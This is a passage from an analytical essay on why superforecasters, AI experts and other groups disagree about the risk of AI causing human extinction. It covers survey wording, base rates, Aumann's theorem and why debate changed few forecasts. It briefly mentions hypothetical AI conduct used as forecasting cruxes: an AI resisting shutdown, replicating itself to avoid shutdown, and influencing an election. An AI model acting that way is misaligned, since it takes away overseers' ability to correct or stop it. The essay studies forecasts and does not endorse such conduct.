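The skeptics and the Good Judgment reviewers were experienced forecasters, though, and may have had settled views before they read anything. The arguments could have more effect on a machine learning researcher who has never come across them. It is also unclear how much the worried participants had read of the case against AI risk, so the studies are better evidence about the effect of reading the case for AI risk than about the effect of knowing the whole debate.

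### The wording of the question

Question wording explains many of the differences between studies. Within the AI Impacts survey, a change in wording doubled AI researchers' median estimate. Which group gives the higher estimate can also depend on how severe a disaster must be to count. Superforecasters gave a lower chance of a catastrophe than experts did in the tournament, but a higher chance of a much smaller disaster on LEAP.

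Wording is a much weaker explanation for a gap within one study, because both groups answered the same question. It could produce such a gap only if the groups reacted to it differently, for example if experts wrote 1% or 5% when they meant "very unlikely". The public may do this, since its median for extinction by nuclear war was 1% both by 2030 and by 2050, although the second period was more than three times as long. But the AI experts' median for extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.02%, so most of them were willing to use very small numbers.

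Earlier estimates could also have influenced the groups differently. The tournament's background notes on AI risk listed seven estimates from previous surveys and forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. Superforecasters and experts saw the same list, but the superforecasters may have been better at ignoring it. Nobody has tested this by showing the list to only some of the people asked.

### Starting from base rates

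Superforecasters learn to start with how often similar events have happened. That method gives a low probability for extinction, which has never happened to humanity, and a high one for accidents that kill 50 people, which happen often. Their forecasts for both kinds of event fit this method. In the economic survey, they relied on past growth even more than the economists did.

The same habit would explain why superforecasters are less worried than specialists about dangers other than AI. In the tournament, they were less worried about nuclear war. In a later study by FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit, nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of a nuclear disaster killing more than 10 million people by 2045, while superforecasters gave 1%. In its work on how AI might assist biological and cyber attacks, however, FRI has so far found that the two groups' forecasts are fairly close.

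Samotsvety is the main counterexample, because its members had excellent forecasting records and still gave high estimates of AI risk. LEAP's superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI, so superforecasters don't always expect slow change. Still, the habit of starting from base rates fits more of the evidence than the other explanations.

That habit is hard to distinguish from a general belief that the world is resilient. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this may reflect how fragile people think the world is, and that some participants may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. But the dangers could also be linked, since someone who thinks AI will make engineered pathogens or nuclear war more likely has good reason to give high estimates for all three.

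The habit may also come more from selection than from training. On questions that resolve within months, expecting little to change is often a good strategy. A tournament that promotes its most accurate 2% may therefore favor people who already thought that way.

### Why no study isolates the effect of training

Some people choose their profession because of what they believe about AI, long before anyone surveys them. A student who finds the arguments for AI risk convincing may go into AI safety, while one who finds them silly is more likely to build products or leave the field.

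The effect is probably strongest among people who work on existential risk. At the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people in the field, the median estimate among 59 attendees was a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100. Their work may have convinced them that the risk is high, or they may have taken it up because they already thought so. People who became less worried may also have changed jobs and stopped attending, which would raise the median even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind.

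Selection also affects the other groups, though less strongly. Training in economics may lead people to trust historical data, but the field may also attract people who already do. LEAP adds another kind of selection by favoring prominent people, because unusual views may help or harm a career.

Statistical adjustment can't easily fix this. Suppose a researcher compares only economists and computer scientists who are equally worried about AI in general. This comparison removes a source of bias if the worry came before their training, but if the training caused the worry, it removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. To find out which came first, the researcher would have to know what people thought before they entered the field.

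### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would draw random samples from complete lists of groups such as authors at machine learning conferences, members of economics departments, staff of AI safety organizations, and superforecasters. The organizers would ask everyone for the probability that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, so that the results could be compared with the A rows. As in the AI Impacts survey, the invitations would not mention AI risk. The organizers would also offer people who declined a larger payment to answer that one question, to see whether their answers differed from those of the participants.

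Everyone would forecast AI risk before reading or discussing anything. They would then say what they had thought about it before entering their field and what they had read on each side. Because people often misremember both, they would also take a short test of the arguments. Finally, they would forecast other dangers and answer some short-run questions, to help measure their general outlook and forecasting habits.

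Testing the remaining explanations would require experiments within each group. The organizers could randomly vary whether people answer in percentages or odds, and whether they first see other people's estimates. They could also randomly assign people to read the best case for AI risk, the best case against it, or something unrelated. If reading the case for AI risk raised computer scientists' forecasts but not superforecasters', for example, familiarity with the arguments would matter more for people new to them.

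Such a study would have to be large because forecasts vary so much. If a typical forecast differs from the middle of its group by a factor of 30, a study needs about 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an eightfold gap between groups, and about 380 per group to have the same chance of detecting a twofold gap. With 60 people in each field, roughly as many as in LEAP, it would reliably detect only gaps of nearly sixfold or more. So even if LEAP's economists and computer scientists gave similar forecasts of catastrophe, the two professions could still differ moderately.

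Random sampling would give a fair picture of what each profession thinks, but it would not show whether training caused the differences. Testing that would require assigning training at random. An AI safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose by lottery among candidates it rated about equally, and ask both winners and losers for forecasts before the program and two years later. Comparing how the two groups' forecasts changed would measure the fellowship's effect, though only on people who already wanted to join.

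## Why debate changed so few forecasts

In 2022 and 2023, skilled forecasters and AI specialists spent weeks or months explaining their reasoning to each other, and most of them ended with forecasts close to their original ones. In *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), Karger and his co-authors called this the most puzzling scientific question the tournament had raised. How puzzling it is depends on how much rational people who disagree about a fact should converge once they have heard each other's reasons.

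### When rational people must agree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people must make identical forecasts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, sets out the conditions. Everyone must have the same priors, the probabilities they give before seeing any evidence, and must update them by the rules of probability. Their current forecasts and their rationality must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about both, knows that the others know, and so on without end.

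The theorem works because a forecast reveals something about the evidence behind it. Suppose two people both start at 1% and study different evidence, which leaves one at 0.12% and the other at 20%. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. One body of evidence divided the odds by about eight, and the other multiplied them by about 25. If the two are independent, both people can combine them:

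combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / starting odds

The combined forecast is about 2.9%, and both should adopt it. But if they had both started at 10%, the same two forecasts would combine to 0.27%, because moving from 10% to 20% takes only weak evidence of danger. If they had both started at 0.1%, the combined forecast would be 23%.

The 0.12% and 20% are the final medians of the skeptics and the concerned camp in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The two camps had no agreed starting point, so a skeptic who heard "20%" could not tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from a different prior. *The Unilateralist's Curse* says that identical priors are the most doubtful assumption when people apply Aumann's theorem to real disputes, and that it can be hard to make everyone's honest forecast common knowledge. The participants also didn't assume that the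 other camp was rational. One skeptic, called Blake in the study, complained that the concerned camp spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". The theorem therefore doesn't show that either camp was irrational.

### Whether the other side is equally competent

Conciliationism, a view in philosophy, is less demanding than Aumann's theorem. It holds that if you learn that someone as competent and well informed as you disagrees with you, you should move towards their view. In the usual example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither should stay confident in their own answer, even before they check the sums.

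The strictest version gives both opinions equal weight. For forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, averaging the probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging on the log-odds scale gives 1.7%. To reach even the lower figure, the median skeptic would have had to raise their forecast fourteenfold.

The main reply is that each side may reasonably doubt that the other is equally competent on this question. A skeptic can point to years of accurate forecasts, and a concerned researcher to years of studying AI. The available records don't show which matters more. On the tournament's 38 settled questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Evidence about longer periods is scarce, but *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts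 made in 1988 and 1997 for five, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic. Nobody knows whether specialists have an advantage in forecasting AI risk.

The reply is also easy to abuse. A skeptic might doubt a researcher's judgment only because the researcher says 20%, or a concerned expert might discount superforecasters only because they don't see the danger. Both would be treating the disagreement itself as a reason to dismiss the other side. Many conciliationists therefore require people to judge each other's competence on grounds independent of the dispute. A poor record of forecasting AI progress would be a fair reason to discount someone's view of AI risk. The skeptic who would have ignored a change of mind by alignment researchers, because they seemed to think so differently from him, had a weaker reason.

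### How shared evidence can widen the gap

Two people who respond correctly to the same news can still end up further apart in percentage points. If they agree on how strongly the news points to danger, each should multiply their odds by the same factor. The table shows how this would change the two camps' final medians.

| Effect of the news on the odds | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
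|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| Doubles them | 0.24% | 33% | 33.1 |
| Halves them | 0.06% | 11% | 11.1 |
| Multiplies them by 208 | 20% | 98% | 78.1 |

In every row the concerned person's odds are 208 times the skeptic's. Alarming news widens the gap in percentage points and reassuring news narrows it, even though both people react identically. So the gap can persist or widen without anyone ignoring the evidence. As the last row shows, the skeptic would need evidence strong enough to double their odds nearly eight times to reach the concerned person's present view.

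If two people keep agreeing about what the evidence means, enough shared evidence would eventually move both their forecasts toward 0% or 100%. The camps may not have agreed. Rosenberg and colleagues describe how a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" could mean different things to different people. Someone who already expects dangerous AI will imagine a system that defies a powerful government, while someone who doesn't will imagine a harmless incident that technically counts as a yes. The two could then draw different conclusions from the same answer.

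### Engagement, theory and analogies

Critics of the 2022 tournament thought its participants had engaged too little with each other's arguments. One participant later recalled that people had already been working for months when the organizers brought superforecasters and experts together, and that posting in the forum, which was required in the first team stage, was by then optional. He also wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. These are good reasons to doubt that the tournament tested persuasion well, but they apply much less to the 2023 study, which had moderated calls and in which the skeptics worked a median of 80 hours. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that critics can complain of too little engagement in any such study, and that he would like to know what they think the limiting factor is. It might be lack of time for the concerned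 participants, who worked far fewer hours, but that answer is not convincing for the skeptics.

A better explanation is that the camps had different standards for theoretical arguments with many steps. FRI asked how forecasts would change if, by 2030, researchers had a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work in theory. Both camps gave such a solution a 5% chance. It would have cut the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic's would have stayed at 0.1%. Skeptics reacted more to things an AI might actually do. The median skeptic's forecast would have risen to at least 1% if an AI had, on its own initiative, changed or heavily influenced the result of an election.

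This helps explain why weeks of reading and discussion had so little effect. The skeptics were waiting for observations, but a debate mostly conveys arguments. Some of the concerned participants understood this objection. One of them, Stella, summarized it as a worry that long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong. Different standards of evidence can't explain the whole gap, however, because even the alarming demonstrations that FRI asked about would have left the median skeptic at around 1%, far below the concerned camp.

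The camps also started from different analogies. The skeptics reasoned from a world that changes slowly, and the concerned from species that died out after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. People can settle a factual premise by looking it up, and one concerned participant did lower their forecast after reconsidering how often other species had died out. But the claim that AI would be to humans what humans were to mammoths is a causal premise about something that has never happened, so debaters can't look it up. In Aumann's terms, the two analogies act as different priors, which discussion alone need not remove.

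Reliance on trusted peers probably made both positions more stable. Each camp said it would change its mind if its own peers did, but if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to move, the median will never move. Participants in one-on-one calls also knew that they were hearing from one dissenter, while many people they respected shared their view. Whether those peers should outweigh the dissenter depends on how independently they reached their views. A hundred forecasters who learned the same method and read each other's comments provide less evidence than a hundred independent forecasters would, and the same applies to researchers who learned about AI risk from the same few authors.

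### Motivated reasoning without feedback

Karger and colleagues prefer a psychological explanation in their 2025 journal article. They write that the lack of change in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if participants had limited reasoning ability and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. Forecasters have a strong reason to take an opponent's objection seriously if they will be scored next month, but not if the question is about 2100.

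People who believed strongly in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Both findings are what one would expect if beliefs stray furthest where feedback can't correct them.

A concerned expert could reply that the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, so it should be small now and large later. Similarly, a doctor may give a young smoker almost no chance of dying of lung cancer within five years but a substantial chance within fifty, and the gap alone doesn't show that the second estimate is biased. Testing whether the AI forecasts rise too steeply would require comparing each person's forecasts with when that person expects AI to become powerful.

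The expert could explain the overestimates too. Someone who finds an argument convincing will expect it to convince other intelligent people, and someone whose colleagues are mostly worried will guess that worry is common. These mistakes about other people may reveal a sheltered social circle, but they don't show that the argument for AI risk is wrong.

The expert's best reply is that the skeptics received no feedback either. As Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, humanity's survival to 2100 would be little help in judging whether 3% or 0.4% had been the better forecast. If AI causes extinction, the skeptics will not be alive to learn they were wrong. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore risks less embarrassment than someone at 50%, whose forecast would look rather poor if humanity survived. The short-run scores published by the Forecasting Research Institute also show no sign that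 people worried about AI forecast worse in general.

Motivated reasoning is therefore a plausible reason why both camps barely changed their forecasts, but we can't tell from this which camp is biased. The tournament provides some evidence that feedback matters. The AI experts barely changed their forecasts of extinction during the debate, but they drastically cut their forecast of the cost of the largest AI experiment. Unlike an extinction forecast, a cost forecast can be checked against later figures. But a cost is also easier to look up and less tied to anyone's identity, so feedback may not be the only reason for the difference.

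### Discussions that did change minds

Debate has worked well in forecasting when results came quickly. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), a paper on structured debate between forecasters, cites the Good Judgment Project as evidence that group forecasting works well when it centers on debate. The project's teams wanted accurate scores and had no shared position to defend, so a teammate's objection was useful to everyone. The questions also had short time horizons. In a related comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, mentioned by Rosenberg and colleagues, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

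Scientists in adversarial collaborations can also get feedback, because they usually run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers 29 scholars from 13 such projects, about a third of whom reported a change in their beliefs. One team found that its conflict with an existing model came partly from its own choice of analysis. More often, scholars kept their theory but learned under which conditions it holds. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered the survey, so the results probably overstate the method's success. The participants in the 2023 AI study could agree on what to look for by 2030, but they had no experiment they could run at the time.

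However, people can change their minds about AI risk without feedback. In March 2026, Nate Soares, one of the five alignment researchers in FRI's 2023 question, spoke at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event had a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote with the host, compares 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event.

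| How much attendees already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

One attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups started with similar estimates, so a higher starting point doesn't explain why the experts' estimates didn't rise. The pattern suggests that an argument affects people most when they first hear it. By 2023, the skeptics had already spent months in a tournament that covered AI risk, and the concerned participants were specialists, so both camps resembled the Harvard experts more than the newcomers.

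The change was also smaller than it sounds. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by 1.29. In the 2023 study, the fall in the concerned group's mean divided the odds by 1.27. So the average attendee moved about as far in an hour at Harvard as the average concerned participant did in eight weeks, but in the opposite direction. Some of the Harvard shift may not have been persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to report more worry, even anonymously. There was no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the event, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

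People may also be more willing to change their minds when they think they are debating an AI. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either another person or an AI model. Those who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of greater agreement with that opponent afterwards. Perhaps conceding a point to a machine feels less like losing. But this is only a correlation, and people may instead have decided that their opponent was an AI because they agreed with them.

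The next table compares the main cases.

| Discussion | Time until the answer | What participants had at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment teams | Usually months | Accuracy scores | More accurate forecasts |
| Scientific adversarial collaborations | Until the joint data came in | Their published theories | About a third reported changing their beliefs |
| Harvard event | No date set | Little, as answers were anonymous | A third raised their estimates |
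| AI study of 2023 | Until 2030 for most cruxes, 2100 for the main question | Reputations, and for some a career | Medians moved little |

Quick feedback seems to help people change their minds, but the Harvard result shows that they don't always need it. Having little invested in an opinion may matter as much. The AI participants had defended their views in writing, and some of the concerned participants had built careers on them. Some skeptics may also have seen little practical value in agreeing on a number. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance.

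### A reasonable standoff or a failure to listen

Forecasts can stay apart for good reasons, so the way people respond to new evidence is a better test of whether they listened than the size of the remaining gap. The 2023 participants said in advance how they would react to particular events, so their later forecasts can be checked against those answers. The median skeptic said they would raise their forecast tenfold if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. To be consistent with that answer, a skeptic who saw the finding and stayed at 0.1% would need to point to reassuring news that had offset it. The concerned camp would be harder to test this way, because its median forecast would fall only slightly if nobody reported such a finding by the end of 2030.

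This test works only if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as the event. Otherwise, the skeptic can dismiss a positive result as a technicality, and the concerned expert can blame a negative result on a failure to look hard enough.

A standoff is reasonable only if each side can explain why it doubts the other's competence without mentioning the disputed forecast, and applies its standards to its own arguments. For example, a skeptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments about AI should also distrust equally long arguments that AI will be safe. A concerned expert who dismisses base rates because AI is unprecedented should be just as wary of citing how often species went extinct after encountering humans.

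A third sign is whether someone's revisions are predictable. A forecast should already include everything the forecaster expects to learn, so future revisions should average zero. Suppose a skeptic's forecast goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, then 0.4%, then 0.8%. A consistent forecaster at 0.1% can see at most a one-in-eight chance of ever reaching 0.8%, so such a rise should be uncommon, even if each step looks open-minded. If a whole group's forecasts rose this way, one big surprise that affected everyone might explain it. If they rose in small steps over many years, each after unrelated news, the group had probably been giving the other side's arguments too little weight. The same would be true of concerned experts whose forecasts drifted down year after year as the disasters they expected failed to appear.
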